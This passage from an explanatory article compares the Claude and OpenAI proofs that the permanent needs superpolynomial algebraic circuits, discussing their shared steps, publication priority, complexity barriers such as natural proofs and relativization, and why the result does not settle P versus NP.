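The rank argument in the Claude proof must either do something that neither example does or use an extra fact that holds only in its case. The case split could provide such a fact. Fortnow also says that the proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, but we can't tell from this what is in the table.

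### Which steps the proofs share

After a first look, Aaronson thought the techniques in the two papers "look similar". 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas and differ in some key steps, without naming any. 凤凰网 describes two separate routes to the same conclusion. Of the three, only Aaronson mentions specific steps of the proofs.

The best-supported similarity is the diagonalization at the end, since Fortnow also reports one in the Claude proof. His account differs slightly from Aaronson's in that the diagonalization settles only one of two cases. Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson describes the polynomial it constructs, so the two papers' polynomials could be the same or completely different. Either way, Valiant's theorem would transfer the bound to the permanent.

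Aaronson is the only source for the compression. He describes it in the same few words for both papers, and those words would fit either a compression of circuits or a conversion between large powers of tensors. Fortnow doesn't use the term. If the Claude proof gets its compression from a duality theorem and the preprint builds one directly, then Aaronson's impression and the Chinese reports would all be accurate.

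No account of the preprint mentions a counterpart to the spectrum or to the rank case, but that doesn't show that the preprint lacks one. Aaronson doesn't mention the spectrum or the rank argument in the Claude paper either, and Fortnow found both there. Fortnow doesn't discuss the preprint.

OpenAI's preprint is less than half as long as the Claude paper, possibly because it has only one case to deal with. But the Claude paper also covers characteristic 2, and some of its extra forty pages may be background or explanation. 凤凰网 counts more than a hundred references in it, the oldest from 1918. Faisal reports that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation, which could have made the paper longer or shorter.

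The starting assumption of each proof is also undocumented. If both papers argue by contradiction, the Claude paper must start from a weaker assumption, because its bound requires ruling out larger circuits. Its intermediate estimates must therefore be tighter.

The two arguments certainly differ in their quantitative bounds. To rule out circuits of size n^r, the Claude bound needs log₂ n to be about r³ and the preprint's bound needs it to be about r⁴, so the preprint loses an extra factor of r somewhere. Either a single less efficient step or a completely different method could explain this, so the exponents don't show whether the two proofs take similar routes.

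The other known difference is that the preprint's bound covers border circuits. This might weaken its exponent, but no one has reported that it does. It is unclear whether the Claude proof would extend to border circuits. For tensors, the asymptotic spectrum hardly distinguishes between exact and approximate computation, because recovering n copies of W from their approximation adds only a factor of 2n + 1. In a general circuit the corresponding factor can be exponential, so a spectrum for circuits might differ between exact and border circuits.

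### Who was first

Anthropic published first. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's paper went online in the company's GitHub repository at 5:43 a.m. Beijing time on November 24, and OpenAI's followed at 9:30 a.m., 3 hours and 47 minutes later. In California, where both companies are based, those times were 1:43 p.m. and 5:30 p.m. on November 23.

The gap of 3 hours and 47 minutes is too short for OpenAI to have worked out its proof from Anthropic's paper in any ordinary way. OpenAI would have had to write 440,000 lines of Lean at more than 1,900 lines a minute, all of which had to pass Lean's checks. It would also have had to turn a 70-page argument into a 30-page one with a different exponent and an added result on border circuits. OpenAI much more likely had most of its proof before Anthropic's release. The release may still have affected when OpenAI announced its proof, since a company with a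 finished proof has an obvious reason to publish quickly once a competitor does.

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI dates its own result to November 6 in the repository's log, 17 days before either paper appeared, but offered no evidence for this. OpenAI could easily have created such evidence at the time by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing the proof, a short string that reveals nothing about the contents but that no other file is likely to match. Once the file was released, anyone could have computed its fingerprint and confirmed that the file existed when the fingerprint was published.

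Anthropic hasn't said when Claude found its proof, so even a confirmed date of November 6 would not settle who found a proof first. 凤凰网 notes that neither company disclosed how long its model had worked on the problem.

miho calls the proofs independently developed. The short gap and the different bounds support this as far as the final papers are concerned. They can't exclude that one company heard something about the other's progress beforehand, although no report on these proofs alleges it. Independence also doesn't mean that the two models started from separate bodies of work. Both could draw on the same decades of published research, which might by itself explain why two proofs combine a compression with a diagonalization.

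凤凰网 reports that the Claude paper cites a manuscript credited to OpenAI, but doesn't give the manuscript's title. Several manuscripts in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, a selection of the October manuscripts, would be relevant. One proves the cubic lower bound for writing the permanent as a determinant. Others improve the lower bounds for circuits of depth three and, under an additional restriction, depth five. The manuscript on matrix multiplication could also be the one cited, since the asymptotic spectrum comes from that subject. All of these had been public for weeks. A citation to one of them would show that the Claude paper took account of OpenAI's earlier work, but not that Anthropic had seen the preprint.

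Anthropic had its own earlier result on the permanent, a lower bound of n⁴/log n for formulas. The paper is undated, but it almost certainly came before the Claude proof, because a superpolynomial bound for circuits also holds for formulas and eventually exceeds n⁴/log n. So both companies had probably been working on lower bounds for the permanent before November 23, which makes it less surprising that the two proofs came on the same day.

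According to 凤凰网, OpenAI leaves the question of priority to mathematicians in its repository. They usually go by the date of publication, which favours Anthropic, but they often credit both proofs when the two appear close together and neither depends on the other. In complexity theory, for example, Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved in 1987 that a class of problems solvable with very little memory is closed under complement. The theorem bears both names, and they shared the 1995 Gödel Prize for it.

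## Why known barriers do not block the proof, and what it says about P and NP

Complexity theorists have proved that several families of methods cannot separate P from NP. These results, known as barriers, show where a successful proof has to differ from earlier ones. They give no reason to doubt a bound that Lean has checked.

### Natural proofs

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described one such barrier in 1994. It concerns Boolean functions, which turn n bits into one bit. To prove that a function has no small circuit, one usually shows that it has some property that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich noticed that in nearly all known proofs, a sizeable share of all functions had the property, and one could test for it in time polynomial in the length of the function's truth table, which lists its outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs. They called such proofs natural.

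A natural proof against all polynomial-size circuits would break standard cryptography. Cryptographers rely on pseudorandom functions. A small circuit can compute such a function from a secret key, but no feasible test should be able to distinguish it from a random function. The property used in a natural proof would provide such a test, because a random function has the property with sizeable probability, while a pseudorandom function never does, since it has a small circuit. For n = 20 input bits, the truth table has about a million bits, so a test whose running time is the cube of the table's length takes about 10¹⁸ steps. Cryptographers expect attacks on keys thousands of bits long to take far more steps than that. If they are right, no natural proof can show that an NP problem lacks polynomial-size circuits.

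In the algebraic version, the list of a polynomial's coefficients replaces the truth table, and the test is itself a polynomial. For example, if the quadratic ax² + bxy + cy² is the square (px + qy)², then a = p², b = 2pq and c = q², so b² − 4ac = 0. The quadratic xy has b² − 4ac = 1, so it is not the square of a linear expression. A nonzero polynomial in the coefficients is called an equation for a class if it is zero for every polynomial in the class, as b² − 4ac is for squares.

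*Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* (Forbes, Shpilka and Volk, 2017) calls a lower bound algebraically natural if it uses an equation with a circuit of size polynomial in the number of coefficients. Arguments based on rank are algebraically natural because low rank makes certain determinants vanish, and determinants are easy to compute. Many polynomials pass the test, as required, because a nonzero equation vanishes at few points.

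This barrier holds exactly when VP contains a "succinct hitting set", a collection of polynomials with small circuits such that no easily computed equation vanishes on all of them. Grochow, Kumar and colleagues independently found the same condition in *Towards an algebraic natural proofs barrier via polynomial identity testing* (2017). The barrier has a weaker foundation than the Boolean one because no standard cryptographic assumption was known to imply that such a set exists. As evidence that one does, Forbes and colleagues constructed succinct hitting sets against several restricted kinds of circuits.

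Other evidence concerns different classes. *Variety Membership Testing, Algebraic Natural Proofs, and Geometric Complexity Theory* (2019) shows that any set of equations defining a certain class of tensors includes at least one equation that has no polynomial-size circuits. The result assumes that unsatisfiable logic puzzles don't all have short certificates that a randomized test can check.

*If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it* (2020) shows that VNP has no easily computed equations if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size. The November bounds are too weak to meet that condition. A polynomial of degree n in n variables can have more than 2ⁿ coefficients, so the argument works only if the permanent of some matrix whose size is polynomial in n has no circuits of size about 2ⁿ. The preprint's bound rules out circuits of that size only for matrices of size about exp(n^(4/5)).

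### Which condition the preprint's argument fails

Aaronson wrote that diagonalization "should" let both November proofs evade the natural proofs barrier. The usual reason is that a diagonal argument constructs one particular hard function. Being equal to that function implies having no small circuits, but only one function has this property, so it can't be used to tell random functions from pseudorandom ones.

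Over the complex numbers, if a polynomial is not a limit of polynomials with small circuits, then some equation vanishes on every polynomial with small circuits but not on this one. So if the preprint's border bound is correct, there is an equation for VP that is nonzero at the permanent, however the proof found its hard polynomial. The only condition in the algebraic version that can fail is that the equation must be easy to compute.

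Nobody has reported how hard the equation is to compute. If it turned out to be easy, that would mean VP contains no succinct hitting set and the algebraic barrier doesn't exist, but it would not invalidate the proof.

The Claude paper's rank argument looks more like a natural proof. But it settles only one of two cases, so it does not necessarily give an equation for all of VP.

### Relativization

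Diagonalization faces a different barrier, which Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay discovered in 1975. They gave computers an oracle, a subroutine that answers questions of some fixed kind in one step. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others.

One oracle that makes P and NP equal is an oracle that answers every question a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory. A computer can try all the guesses of an NP computation one after another and reuse the same memory each time. One call to the oracle therefore answers any NP question, even if the NP computation uses the oracle too.

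An oracle that recognizes at most one secret string of each length can make P and NP different. Someone who guesses the secret string can confirm it with one call to the oracle. A computer without a guess has to search, and at length 100 a million calls cover almost none of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings.

A diagonalization argument that only runs other programs and reverses their answers still works when every program has access to the same oracle. If such an argument proved P ≠ NP, it would also prove P ≠ NP relative to the first oracle, where P = NP. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in June 2026 that simulation and diagonalization will not settle P versus NP.

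A similar argument applies to algebraic circuits. If they had an extra operation that computes a permanent in one step, the permanent would have a circuit of size 1. A correct lower bound proof must therefore fail when this operation is available, so it has to use the fact that circuits only add and multiply. Many standard tools use this fact. For example, Valiant's graphs represent additions and multiplications but have no counterpart for an arbitrary extra operation.

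This doesn't identify the key step in the preprint. Aaronson wrote that there was "probably also a story to tell" about how the proofs avoid an algebraic form of relativization, but he didn't yet know how to tell it. The first commenter on his post asked whether such a barrier even exists. Fortnow doesn't address the question in his posts of November 24 and December 3.

Adding some algebra to a diagonalization is not enough to settle P versus NP. The argument that Σ₂P is in MA if the permanent is easy to compute already avoids the relativization barrier, because it expands permanents along their first row, and an arbitrary oracle has no such rule. But in 2008, Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the barrier to known techniques of this kind, and called the extension algebrization.

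### Geometric complexity theory

Mulmuley and Sohoni's program was an attempt to avoid these barriers. It uses the symmetry of polynomials, which the quadratics above illustrate. Replacing x and y with linear combinations of x and y turns squares into squares and multiplies b² − 4ac by a constant. For instance, replacing x with 3x turns xy into 3xy, which changes b² − 4ac from 1 to 9.

The expressions of degree 2 in a, b and c form a six-dimensional space, which splits into two blocks that such substitutions never mix. The first block consists of the multiples of b² − 4ac, and the second has dimension five. The first block vanishes on squares, so only the second is present there. Both blocks are present on the polynomials that substitutions produce from xy. If xy were a limit of squares, every block present for xy would also be present for squares. The first block is not, so xy is not a limit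 of squares.

Mulmuley and Sohoni hoped to do the same with the determinant in place of squares and the permanent in place of xy, after multiplying the permanent by a power of an extra variable to make the degrees match. An occurrence obstruction is a block that is present for the permanent but absent for the determinant. Representation theory, the study of symmetry through linear algebra, lets one look for such a block without writing down an equation.

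In 2016, Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that this plan fails. Once the determinant has size at least n²⁵, every block present for the n × n permanent is also present for the determinant. Occurrence obstructions therefore cannot prove a lower bound above n²⁵, so they cannot prove a superpolynomial bound, which must exceed every fixed power of n. Their theorem does not rule out the more refined plan of counting how often each block appears.

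Neither November proof uses the program. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow declined to guess what this means for the program's future. Its methods could still be useful for stronger bounds or for other polynomials.

### Why P ≠ NP does not follow

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The Claude paper's abstract leaves open whether P and NP differ, according to 凤凰网.

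According to Fortnow, a true Boolean counterpart of the November theorem would be that circuits of AND, OR and NOT operations, with polynomial size and depth of order (log n)², cannot compute every function in #P. This is the class of functions that count the solutions of NP problems. The depth is limited because every VP circuit can be flattened to this depth.

VP ≠ VNP does not imply even that. An algebraic circuit has to compute the permanent as a polynomial, while a Boolean circuit only has to output the right number for each matrix of zeros and ones. A Boolean circuit can also work with individual digits. For example, it can find the last binary digit of the permanent by computing the determinant, because the two are always both even or both odd. An algebraic circuit over the rational numbers has no operation that extracts a digit. Nobody knows whether working with digits could make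 counting easy.

Fortnow illustrates the difference by comparing two tests. Randomness makes it easy to test whether a VP circuit computes a nonzero polynomial, but testing whether a depth-2 circuit of ANDs and ORs is ever true is NP-complete. For example, if each of 100 variables gets a random value from a set of 10,000 numbers, their product is zero with probability at most 1%, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. If the variables can only be 0 or 1, the product is an AND, and a random input makes it true with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

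Even a proof of the Boolean counterpart would not settle P versus NP, since counting solutions can be much harder than deciding whether one exists. When a 0-1 matrix records which workers (rows) can do which jobs (columns), its permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Standard matching algorithms decide in polynomial time whether there is such an assignment, but counting such assignments is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in #P.

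Lower bounds for unrestricted Boolean circuits are still much weaker than the new algebraic ones. In November 2026, *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* gave the first superlinear lower bound for E^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an oracle for NP. The bound is of order n · √(log n) and holds for infinitely many n. The factor √(log₂ n) is only 4 when n = 65,536. Proving P ≠ NP with circuits would require a superpolynomial bound for a problem in NP, a class that most researchers believe is much smaller than E^NP.

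### Implications in the other direction

The known implications run from Boolean hardness to algebraic hardness. Bürgisser (2026) recalls in *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz Implies Algebraic Hardness of Permanent* his 2000 result that if polynomial-size Boolean circuits cannot compute all of #P, then VP and VNP differ over the complex numbers. His proof assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers.

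A Boolean circuit can easily simulate a small algebraic circuit for the permanent if the algebraic circuit's only constants are 0 and 1. The Boolean circuit computes modulo a prime larger than the permanent, which keeps all the numbers short. For a 10 × 10 matrix of zeros and ones, any prime above 10! = 3,628,800 is large enough.

A constant such as √2, which satisfies x² = 2, has to be replaced by a whole number that satisfies the same equation modulo the prime. The number 3 works modulo 7, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2, but no number works modulo 5. The generalized Riemann hypothesis implies that some suitable primes are small enough for the Boolean circuit to handle.

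Anthropic published a proof of the hypothesis in November, shortly before the Claude paper, so Bürgisser's implication no longer depends on an assumption. But the implication only shows that VP ≠ VNP, which is now known, follows from the hardness of #P. It does not show the converse, so the theorem leaves open whether #P is hard.

A result about algebraic circuits may imply a form of P ≠ NP for computers that handle complex numbers exactly. Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale introduced this model in 1989. Each arithmetic operation and each test for zero takes one step. The model has its own versions of P and NP, and its basic NP-complete problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations has a complex solution.

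Bürgisser conjectures that a superpolynomial border bound for VNP would separate these versions of P and NP, at least when the program may differ for each input length. The preprint would provide such a bound, but the conjecture is unproved.

The resultant of a system of equations is a polynomial in the system's coefficients that is zero exactly when the system has a nonzero solution. For the system ax + by = 0 and cx + dy = 0, it is ad − bc. Bürgisser reports that, in a partial result from October 2026, Bhargav, Curticapean and colleagues proved that if the resultants of quadratic systems had polynomial-size circuits, then VP would equal VNP over the complex numbers. Together with the November theorem, this shows that these resultants have no such circuits.

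A program could decide whether a system has a solution by testing some multiple of the resultant for zero, without computing the resultant itself. A multiple of a hard polynomial might be easier to compute than the polynomial. Bürgisser's conjecture would follow if the October result held for all nonzero multiples.

### What experts expect

Before October, Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97%. He lowered it to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the November proofs. Bürgisser showed that if VP and VNP were equal, NP would have polynomial-size circuits. Ruling out that equality is one reason for a small increase in confidence.

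Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but on November 24 he called the question "far out of reach for man or machine." In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026), he wrote that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A proof has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every neural network of feasible size, and he sees no good way to do that. 张, citing New Scientist, reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford also thinks P versus NP needs new mathematical methods.

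Aaronson said nobody knows whether a proof of P ≠ NP might come tomorrow, next month or in a year. According to 凤凰网, he said in an interview shortly before the release that a superpolynomial bound for the permanent would make him more inclined to think AI might soon settle P ≠ NP.

A proof of P = NP could endanger codes if it came with a fast algorithm, but a proof of P ≠ NP would not break any. Fortnow notes that even if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use. Public discussion mixes up the two answers. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI companies were holding back dangerous results, under a summary warning that a solution to P versus NP would put bank transactions and nuclear secrets at risk.

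Fortnow's argument is better at explaining why current methods fail than at predicting how long the problem will stay open. A reader of his December post replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, and that the proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres also had to rule out infinitely many possibilities. Recent forecasts in the field are another reason for caution. Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, recalls thinking in January 2026 that the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about the hardness of approximation, would take ten to twenty years to prove, but it took seven months.
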